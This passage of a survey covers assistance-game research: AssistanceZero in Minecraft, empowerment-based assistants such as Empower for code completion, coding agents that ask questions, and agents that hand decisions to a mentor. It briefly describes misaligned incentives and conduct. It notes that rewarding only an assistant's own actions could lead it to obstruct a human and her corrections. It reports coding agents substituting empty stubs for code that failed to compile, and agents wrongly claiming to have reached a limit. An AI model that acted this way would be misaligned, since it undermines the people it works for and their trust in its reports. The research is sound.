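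Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a simulated human close to the Boltzmann model used in most of the earlier games. It finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and it predicted real people's moves very poorly. They tested each assistant with eight different simulated humans, who took a median of 241 actions when working alone. An assistant trained with the Boltzmann-like human reduced this only to 227, while the assistant they chose for the study reduced it to 182.

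### Sixteen people and their houses

Sixteen people then built houses in Minecraft itself. Each had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied because people build a house faster when they have built it before. The researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they were working with.

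Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The 90% confidence intervals were between ±0.3 and ±0.5, so the ranking is fairly clear despite the small group. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). The paper shows the size of this reduction only in a graph.

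The participants had a blueprint in front of them and had already built the house at least once. Someone designing a house as she built it would be more like the learner in the bandit game, and the assistant might mistake her experiments for her plan.

### One broken block

The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants most. In one video that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too tall. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant breaks the rest.

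It can do this because houses are regular. Most walls are level, so their height in one place is evidence of their height everywhere else. If every cell were independent of the others, breaking a block would reveal only the contents of that cell.

Suppose the assistant has added a top row of 28 blocks around a house, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the row is a mistake. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the player will break one of the blocks in the next minute. If it isn't, there is still a 5% chance that she will break one, perhaps to make a window. Seeing her break a block raises the probability of a mistake from 30% to 87%. Seeing her leave the row alone lowers it to 8%. But if she is busy elsewhere and would have corrected a mistake only 30% of the time, seeing her leave the row alone lowers it only to 24%.

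In this example, she does less work if the assistant guesses first than if it waits. If it waits, she has to place the first block whenever the row belongs there, an average of 0.7 actions. If it builds the row at once, she has to act only when the row is wrong and she notices, an average of 0.24 actions. The assistant does all the other work either way. However, if it guesses, there is a 6% chance that a wrong row stays up for the moment. As with the person who complains about the wrong drink, an easy correction lets the assistant act and still learn what it would have learned by waiting.

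Most research on corrections concerns people who push a robot's arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets the person change the scene, which is closer to breaking a block. A robot can easily misread either kind of correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) points out that what someone does during a correction need not show how she wants the whole task done. For example, a Minecraft player might break a block just to get through a wall, then replace it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats when a person steps in as further evidence of her goal. It also describes an earlier method that gives a correction less weight if the robot's current idea of the task explains it poorly.

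### Learning from fewer actions

In simulation, the human took 27% fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, so the assistant had fewer human actions to learn from. How much this matters depends on which actions the human no longer took. In another video, a person outlines a foundation, the assistant starts digging inside the outline, and they finish it together. In a third, she begins a roof and the assistant continues it while she builds another part of the house. In both videos, the assistant takes over work that her first few actions have made predictable, much as other robots began with steps that suited several goals.

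If the assistant is 98% sure that a certain block comes next, watching whether she places it would give the assistant an average of 0.14 bits, compared with 0.97 bits if it is 60% sure. But the expected reward for placing a block that is correct with probability p is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half, so the immediate reward favours taking over in both cases. Only the later rewards, which the search estimates, can give the assistant a reason to wait.

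The assistant also keeps watching the human while it works, because both players act at every step. Fern and colleagues' assistant learned nothing until it passed the turn back. If the Minecraft assistant completes the roof, it doesn't see how she would have done it, but it can still see where she puts the door.

Laidlaw and colleagues don't measure how much information each human action carries, or report how sure the assistant was when it placed its blocks. So their results don't show whether the 179 remaining actions were individually more informative than the original 245. In the videos, the assistant seems to take over predictable work, but a few chosen clips can't establish what happened on average. Because the network predicts the whole house at every step, researchers could measure how informative each human action is by comparing the probability the network gives to the true house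 just before and just after it.

### How people build when they have help

An assistant that learns how someone works alone may misread her once it starts helping. Suppose she always finishes the roof before starting the door when she builds alone. If she now leaves the roof half-built and moves to the door, an assistant that knows only this habit might conclude that she wants half a roof, when she may be leaving the rest for it to finish.

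The recordings behind the simulated humans offer some evidence on this. Five people built houses in 18 sessions, working alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one imitation model on each half and one on all the sessions, then tested all three on sessions held out of training. The table gives each model's cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better.

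| Sessions used for training | Error on building alone | Error on building with help |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| With help | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Both | 1.89 | 1.99 |

The two models trained on half the data each did slightly better than the other at predicting the kind of session they were trained on. If the errors were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the model trained on assisted building gave people's actual moves in assisted sessions a typical probability of 12.7%, and the other model gave them 11.6%. Doubling the data made more difference than matching the kind of session. Five people are too few to show how builders in general respond to help.

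The kind of session also affected the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with each of these simulated humans and tested them with all eight. An assistant trained with a simulated human that imitated solo builders left the human a median of 204 actions to do, compared with 190 for one that imitated people who had help. When the simulated humans also searched ahead, the medians were 181 and 176. The model trained on both kinds of session predicted people best but didn't produce the best assistant, with medians of 201 without search and 182 with it. As Milli and Dragan found with pragmatic robots, a model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily make a robot better at helping them.

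### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

While trying to make PPO work, Laidlaw and colleagues changed the reward so that it counted only the assistant's actions. This made the signal less noisy, and the assistant's share of the house rose slightly, from 2.2% to 3.5%. The human still needed 200 actions. In a footnote, they warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can act instead.

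Suppose one correct block is missing. Under the shared reward, the assistant gets 1 whether the human places it or the assistant does. Under the changed reward, the assistant gets 1 only if it places the block itself, so it would gain by getting in her way. Breaking a wrong block also earns a point, so the assistant would lose by letting her correct its mistakes and gain from any of her mistakes that it could repair. The paper doesn't report that the assistant did any of this.

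Once such an assistant knew what she wanted, it would no longer have a reason to let her build. The share of the house that an assistant builds is a useful statistic, but as a training target it would create much the same incentive.

### Whether a score for household robots counts lost information

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, propose a general way to score robots that help without being asked. They compare what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it, and calculate

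ΔV − ΔC

where ΔV is the change in the value of the goals that the person achieves, and ΔC is the change in the effort she and the robot spend. The score has no term for information that the robot loses by acting.

It can capture the loss indirectly, but only if the evaluation runs long enough to include the wrong drinks that result from the lost information. In the drinks example, a person with no robot gets 0.6 each morning. Relative to that, a robot that takes over scores 0.1 over one morning, and a robot that hands back scores 0. Over ten mornings, taking over scores 1.0, while handing back once and then serving what she chose scores 3.6. The length of the evaluation also matters for *MindZero* (2026), which scores a helper in a small building game by how much faster the human finishes. *MindZero* notes that a helper that waits too long has little left to do, while one that commits to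 the wrong goal too early can incur large penalties.

Patel and Chernova built GAP, a robot that moves household objects to where a person will soon need them. It chooses moves based on how likely they are, whether the timing is right, and how often the person has accepted similar ones. It doesn't account for what it could learn by letting the person make a move instead.

They tested GAP in simulations of three households. Earlier studies had replayed a fixed record of a person's day, as if she would do the same things whatever the robot did. When a language model instead decided how the simulated person reacted, two earlier methods' scores on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.634 and 0.677 to 0.216 and 0.002. GAP saved the simulated person 17.7% of her actions and disrupted another 11.7%.

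Help can also change what a person wants to do. In one of the paper's examples, someone makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns every morning because she is too busy to make anything else. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may have time for a vegetable omelette, which her past behaviour would never have suggested. The simulated person can't adopt new goals like this, so the tests leave out this effect.

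One comparison comes close to measuring what a robot loses by acting. GAP normally retrains every five days on everything that has happened, including the results of its own moves. In another version, it only watched until the last five days. With a simulated person who followed a fixed script, GAP saved 36.1% of her actions after only watching and 30.8% after acting throughout. But it also disrupted more of her actions after only watching, 16.0% compared with 10.1%, perhaps because it had not yet learned which moves she would accept. One of the earlier methods instead saved more after acting throughout, 20.3% compared with 0.4%. Acting hides some of what the person would have done but also reveals how she responds to help, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

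Her rejections were useful data too. When Patel and Chernova removed rejected robot moves from the training data, the share of her actions that the robot saved fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share it disrupted rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that the removal made the training data less like the homes where the robot would work, since some objects there are in the wrong place because the robot put them there.

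## Coding assistants that stop before an unpredictable choice

Most of the assistants described so far act on a guess about what the human wants or will do next. Some researchers instead train an assistant to keep the human's actions influential, so that she can pursue her goal without the assistant needing to know what it is. They measure her influence as empowerment, the most information her actions could carry about later states of the world.

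### A room with one door

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. For a person in state s, it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of actions, s′ is the state it leads to, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over every rule p(a) she might use to choose her actions, so empowerment depends on what she could do, regardless of how she usually behaves.

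Suppose a person is in a small room with one door. She can stay where she is or walk to the door, and the state records only whether she is inside or outside a minute later. If a box blocks the door, she ends up inside either way, and her empowerment is 0 bits. If the door is open, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the door sticks half the time, it is 0.32 bits, because finding her inside no longer shows whether she tried to leave. A robot that moves the box away from a working door raises her empowerment by 1 bit, without knowing whether she wants to leave.

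When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. In a room with four squares to stand on, her empowerment is 2 bits. Opening a door to a hall with 12 more squares raises it to 4 bits, but opening a cupboard with one square raises it only to 2.32 bits. A robot that can open only one will choose the hall, even if her medicine is in the cupboard.

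### Influence and information about her goal

A person's actions can change what happens without revealing what she wants. Suppose the door is open and she goes out exactly when she wants to, which is half the time. An observer then learns 1 bit about her goal from where she ends up. If she decides by tossing a coin instead, she has just as much influence over where she ends up, but the observer learns nothing about her goal.

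*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines "goal revelation" as the information that the sequence of states reveals about a person's goal. The paper proves that goal revelation can't exceed her empowerment, because her goal affects the world only through her actions. The definition leaves out what a robot can learn from actions that don't change the state. For example, a robot that sees her push against a blocked door can learn that she wants to leave.

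Neither empowerment nor goal revelation guarantees that she gets what she wants. Suppose a lift's buttons are wired to the wrong floors, and she presses the one labelled with the floor she wants. Her choice of button fully determines where she goes, and someone who knows the wiring can work out which floor she wanted from the floor where she gets out, but she never reaches the right one. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, goal revelation and the ability to reach goals were correlated, but agreed on the best state only about half the time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly criticises the usual measure of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals.

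### Moving blocks without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested empowerment as an alternative to inferring goals. In its grid world, heavy blocks surround a simulated human who wants to reach a certain square. A robot can move the blocks but can't see which square she wants. The table gives results for 100 random goals when she starts in the centre. The averages leave out failed attempts.

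| Robot | Reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The failures show how a robot can lose information by acting. When the goal-inferring robot was wrong or unsure, it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited beside the block and could do nothing more to indicate her goal, so neither of them made progress. An empowerment-maximising robot would move the block because the block reduces the number of squares she can reach. This robot takes longer on average because it also clears paths she doesn't need.

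Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that could change their commands. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so they gave the copilot a bonus during training for a wide spread of final positions across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. With the bonus, the copilot learned to keep the craft slow and steady. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented landing, since a craft in the air can still go to more places than one on the ground.

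In the reviews of *AvE* that NeurIPS (2020) published, one reviewer pointed out that this substitute measure could reward danger. Crossing a road away from the pedestrian crossing leads to more varied outcomes than using it, so a wheelchair that maximised the spread of outcomes might avoid the crossing. True empowerment doesn't count variation that the user can't control, which is why the sticking door lowered it. The reviewer also noted that the copilot earned a reward for landing at the right site and could see the user's last 20 commands, so it may have been inferring her goal after all.

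### The influence she actually uses

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) replaces the maximum in the formula with the human's actual behaviour. The resulting measure, effective empowerment, is the information that her actions carry about later states. If the door is open but she goes out only one time in ten, it is 0.47 bits instead of 1. If she never goes out, it is 0, so by this measure opening the door doesn't help her. An assistant can estimate effective empowerment from recorded play, without simulating everything she might do.

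They also prove a link to reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

Here β is her rationality in the Boltzmann formula and e is about 2.718. Higher effective empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of her average reward. For a given level of empowerment, this guarantee weakens as she becomes more rational. The guarantee requires a long horizon, an environment in which she can eventually reach every state, and objectives spread evenly over all states.

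The result averages over everything she might want, so it doesn't protect someone whose goal requires giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant shouldn't discourage them from having a child for that reason. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that an assistant that increases its user's influence can reduce a bystander's.

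In one layout of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a simulated player scored 91 with the empowerment assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred her reward. Because this inference method did worse than random moves, the result is little evidence about inference in general. In another layout, the empowerment assistant waited for the player to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. It followed her because that made her action matter more.

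### Finding where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such an assistant often suggests a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and repair. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

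The training data are finished programs. The method picks a random point in a program and asks a language model how likely the text after that point was. It then keeps the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. The left side measures how surprising the continuation is, in bits, and η is the most surprise the method allows. The assistant never receives ratings from people or an estimate of what they want.

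For example, suppose the next five tokens (short pieces of text) have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 40%. The first four have a combined probability of 84%, and all five have 34%. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, which requires a combined probability above about 80%, so the assistant would learn to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

Because surprise adds up across tokens, the rule can also end a suggestion where there is no real decision. If every token has a probability of 98%, the suggestion stops after ten tokens. For the study with people, Ellis and colleagues raised η to 4, which requires a combined probability of only about 6%, so a training example could include three 50/50 choices in a row. The assistant that people tried therefore limited long runs of guesses but could continue past the first unpredictable choice.

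The connection to empowerment comes from an upper bound. What the programmer's next token tells about the later program can't exceed the entropy of that token:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If the next token is predictable, the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But the bound doesn't show that an unpredictable token has much influence, so it is a better reason to complete predictable text than to stop at unpredictable text.

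### Simulated programmers and 18 real ones

In simulation, a larger language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how many of 554 programming problems each pair solved. The alternatives included untrained assistants, some limited to short suggestions, and assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

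| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though the 21.8% and 19.8% are within each other's margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the gains in these pairings over assistants trained to write the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 108%. Ellis and colleagues don't report how the simulated programmers did alone, so the figures show how the assistants compare but not how much any of them helped.

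Eighteen people worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was Empower, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015, one-sided).

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
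| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. But people might have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, regardless of where it stopped. Only 11 of the 18 rated its suggestions as more relevant, which could easily be chance, and Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved the problem faster or more often. Acceptance is also a poor guide to usefulness. In one simulated pairing, the programmer accepted fewer suggestions from Empower than from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (32% versus 54%), but solved more of the problems with Empower (28% versus 16%).

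### When an unpredictable choice reveals her goal

The uncertainty about her next choice has two parts:

H(choice) = I(choice; θ) + H(choice | θ)

The uncertainty about a programmer's next choice has two parts, what the choice would reveal about her objective and what would remain unpredictable even to someone who knew the objective. In Ellis and colleagues' method, the model that estimates predictability isn't given the programming problem, so text that depends on the problem is harder for it to predict. The assistant therefore tends to stop where the programmer's next token will show what she is trying to do. The assistant's next suggestion builds on the token she types, so her choice still guides it even though the assistant keeps no explicit belief about θ.

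But the two parts can come apart, and neither measures what is at stake. Consider three choices, with made-up losses for getting them wrong:

| Her next choice | Unpredictability | Information about her objective | Expected loss if the assistant picks the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by price or by date (50/50, a wrong guess loses 10) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 5 |
| Name a counter "i" or "idx" (50/50, a wrong guess loses 0.1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.05 |
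| Overwrite a file or keep a backup (98/2, a wrong guess loses 100) | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 2 |

If making a choice herself lowers her reward by 0.5, she should decide how to sort and whether to keep a backup, and the assistant should choose the counter's name. With η at 0.32, Empower would stop for the sorting and the name, but not for the backup. She could still reject the suggestion if she noticed that it overwrote the file. The Minecraft assistant that acted only when it was confident of the player's next move had the same problem, because its confidence didn't depend on how much a mistake would matter.

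*Value of Information* tested an agent that takes the stakes into account. It played a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 and making the right medical diagnosis was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for an agent that asked until its confidence passed the best threshold the researchers could find. Across four kinds of task and several penalty sizes, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it had to estimate what the user might want, which empowerment methods were designed to avoid.

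*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds the same distinction into a benchmark. A person has facts that an agent needs for planning, and each fact has a score for how much regret could result if the agent never learned it. The benchmark also includes control facts that don't change the best plan, so it can test whether an agent asks useful questions or just any question that is still unanswered.

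### Half a million lines and two big questions

An assistant like Empower returns control every few words, but by 2026 programmers were also handing over whole projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. The new version passed all of Bun's tests and became its main version after 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

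He made few decisions, but each affected a great deal of code:

- He decided to port everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He calls these the "only two big questions".
- He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.
- He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
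- When the agents disrupted each other's work, he had Claude ban the commands responsible. When they replaced code that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.
- He decided when to merge the result.

For most of the 11 days he also read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. As in the drinks example, an observation is worth more when there are more chances to use it, and a correction after three files could improve the other 1,445.

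The project needed so few new decisions because people had already made most of them. The old code showed what Bun should do, and its tests made more than a million checks. A new product would have no such record, so an agent would have to learn far more of the objective from the person who wanted it.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and did some necessary work. The obvious Rust translation ran only in test builds, so the work didn't happen in the released program. The choice was predictable but had important consequences, and an agent that stopped only at surprising code would probably have missed it. But leaving the line to Sumner would not have given the agents any new information about his objective. They already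 had the right goal, to keep the behaviour the same, but their translation didn't achieve it.

### Which questions coding agents should ask

Coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often fail to ask necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). An earlier method writes several versions of a program and asks the user a question when they behave differently, but many of these questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA* looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour and filters out the rest. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance between missed and unnecessary questions for all four agents tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter like this would not ask about the name of the counter but could ask about the backup.

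When an agent asks its questions also matters. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark for building software from incomplete requirements, the agent questions a simulated client in a separate phase before development starts. This works for questions about what input the software should take, but not for questions that arise only during the work, such as what to do when the apples for a pie have worms. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes judging agents by whether they raise the right point at the right time and otherwise stay silent.

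Sometimes a person helps an agent most by questioning its work, rather than by giving it information about her objective. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined 162 messages that a person sent to coding agents whose task was to make low-level code run faster. The goal was clear, and only 11 messages stated goals. Every large improvement followed a question from the person that either directed the agent to a different part of the system or rejected its claim to have reached a limit. None followed a message that supplied information the agent lacked. The agents asked 35 structured questions, but 24 of these gave the person the option to accept the current result or stop.

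## Learning over many rounds: mentors and repeated assistance games

A coding agent that has worked with the same programmer for a year should need to ask her less than it did on the first day. Several papers prove this kind of result for an agent that can hand any decision to a human mentor and learn from what she does. In the long run, the agent does about as well as the mentor would, and the share of decisions it hands to her falls toward zero. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead studies a human who may want something different in every round, so the assistant always needs to see what she does.

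Most learning algorithms try everything and keep what works, which is a bad idea if some mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with their "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess which is which, but it can learn the answer by watching a mentor who knows it act once.

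### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to the many possible worlds it might be in. At each step, the agent selects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a set threshold β. Here β measures the agent's pessimism, not human rationality. The agent then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across the selected worlds.

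Suppose the agent considers three worlds, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 in all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third, so its average is 0.81. With β = 0.95, the agent has to count all three worlds, and it prefers the familiar plan.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it learns from the mentor instead. At each step, it draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It hands her the decision if

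X > Y + Z

where X is how well that mentor would do in that world, Y is the value of the agent's own plan in the worst plausible world, and Z is a random positive number. It also hands back whenever Y is 0. If Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent hands back with a probability of 15%. Z can be very small, so the agent continues to hand back occasionally for as long as the mentor seems to have an advantage.

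Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of handing control back to the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

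They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent considers a world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives 0 reward forever after. Until then, no experience can make this alternative less likely relative to the real world. Suppose the agent's belief in the real world never falls below 50%, and it considers the alternative a thousandth as likely as the real world. If β is above 0.9995, the alternative always stays among the worlds the agent plans for. Any plan that causes the event is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent does something else or hands control back to the mentor.

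The designers don't have to list the disasters in advance, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who only watches and intervenes may miss a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never begin it herself. The mentor only has to act as she normally would, whereas the human in the off-switch game had to judge the robot's plan. However, the theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so the robot will also tend to avoid harmless novelties.

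The results require the real world and the mentor's real policy to be among the possibilities the agent considers. They also don't show how long any of this takes, and with a realistic set of possible worlds, the agent would need so much computation that it couldn't be built.

### Handing back when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses a simpler rule, based on how similar the present situation is to earlier ones. The agent never sees a reward and, like the drinks robot, learns only from what the mentor does. Its goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as she would.

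Suppose a canteen robot decides whether to serve leftovers or throw them away. The only thing that matters is how long the food has been in the fridge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cook has a fixed cut-off that the robot doesn't know. The robot gives each possible cut-off a weight and uses the weights to propose an action. In the 2025 version of the method, it then does the following:

- If it has never seen the cook take the proposed action with food of nearly the same age, it hands her the decision.
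- Otherwise it takes the proposed action. In a small random share of rounds, it also asks what she would have done, and lowers the weight of cut-offs that would have given a different answer.

The method relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the robot copies what the cook did with food of a slightly different age, the chance of disaster rises by at most L times the difference in age, for some fixed number L. The robot still makes mistakes, but only when copying what the cook did in a very similar case, so each mistake adds little risk.

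### How quickly the requests become rare

The number of requests is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, if a robot makes √T requests, it makes 100 in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in 1,000,000. The total is ten times as large, but the share of rounds with a request falls from 1% to 0.1%. If each request lowered the reward by 0.4, as in the drinks example, the average loss per round would fall from 0.004 to 0.0004.

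In the canteen, requests about unfamiliar food grow at about this rate, but the random checks grow faster. The table uses the 2025 paper's settings for a single feature and leaves out constant factors and logarithms, so it shows how the quantities grow, not their actual values.

| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest age difference that counts as familiar | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Requests about unfamiliar food (√T) | 100 | 1,000 |
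| Random checks (T^(3/4)) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Mistakes (T^(1/4)) | 10 | 32 |
| Total added risk, as a multiple of L | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The robot makes more mistakes over the longer period, but the total risk falls because a robot planning for that period uses a stricter standard of familiarity from the start. The 2024 paper gave a weaker bound on requests of T^(5/6) for one feature, or 100,000 requests in a million rounds.

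With more features, the share falls much more slowly. The 2025 bound on requests for n features is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants. With ten features, it allows about 530,000 requests in a million rounds, and the share doesn't fall to 10% until 10²² rounds. This is an upper limit, so a robot might need fewer requests in practice. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest starting the robot with existing data so that it has less to learn from requests.

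### What the mentor results assume

The guarantees also depend on the mentor following a fixed rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A rule with a single cut-off qualifies if the ages of the food vary randomly enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, a robot that makes a sublinear number of requests can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

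The proof divides the scale into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that seeing the mentor act in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, 1,000,000 rounds and 1,000 requests. The robot makes no requests in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of the rounds that fall in them. With L = 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, so about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the robot with roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

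The robot must also judge how similar two situations are. This is easy when they differ only in a single number, such as the age of food, but according to the 2025 paper, reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. If the robot mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it acts when it should hand the decision back to the human.

The 2025 paper extends the method from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when actions have lasting effects. It splits the agent's regret relative to the mentor into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent reaches, and the other from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have. An irreversible mistake could affect every later round, so the second part is at most T times the total added risk. With one feature, that risk shrinks like T^(−1/4), so the regret grows like T^(3/4) and the average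 regret per round tends to zero.

Both papers measure the robot against its mentor, so a robot with a mediocre mentor may become only as good as she is. According to the 2025 paper, an earlier method by Kosoy (2019) can do better than a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but it assumes finitely many situations and possible worlds.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

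As more AI systems come into use, there may not be enough people to supervise each one. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each round, it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but could lead to an unlimited loss.

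The agent gets no information when it abstains, so, unlike the canteen robot, it can learn only by acting. It acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting wherever its experience shows that the policy does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average regret per round tends to zero.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. If every input is very unfamiliar, they show that no algorithm can make the average regret tend to zero, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting would help. In those conditions, abstaining avoids disaster but teaches the agent nothing, whereas handing a decision to a mentor can avoid disaster and also teach the agent.

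### A new objective every morning

The canteen cook's rule never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a repeated game in which the human acts on a new objective θ in each of T rounds. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then see the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The objectives can come in any order, but they don't depend on what the players do.

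Suppose a woman is equally likely to want porridge or fruit salad each morning. She sets out a bowl or a plate, and a robot adds the food. The right food is worth 1 in a bowl and 0.6 on a plate, and the wrong food is worth 0.

If she always sets out a bowl, she does her own part of the work as well as possible, but the robot has to guess the food, and the average reward is 0.5. If she sets out a bowl for porridge and a plate for fruit salad, the robot can always get the food right, and the average reward is 0.8. In this example, she should do her own part slightly worse on half the mornings, because her choice of dish also shows the robot which food to get.

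The reverse code works equally well, as with Fisac and colleagues' red and blue buttons, but if the human uses one code and the robot expects the other, they get 0. So they have to learn a shared code while using it.

The paper measures their success by assistance regret:

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σ (reward received in round t)

Here π_H is a fixed rule for turning her objective into an action, and π_A is a fixed rule for turning her action into a response. The maximum is over all pairs of such rules, chosen with hindsight, and α is the fraction of the best pair's total that the players have to match. Over 100 mornings with 50 of each wish, the best pair gets 80. If the players get 70, their regret with α = 1 is 10.

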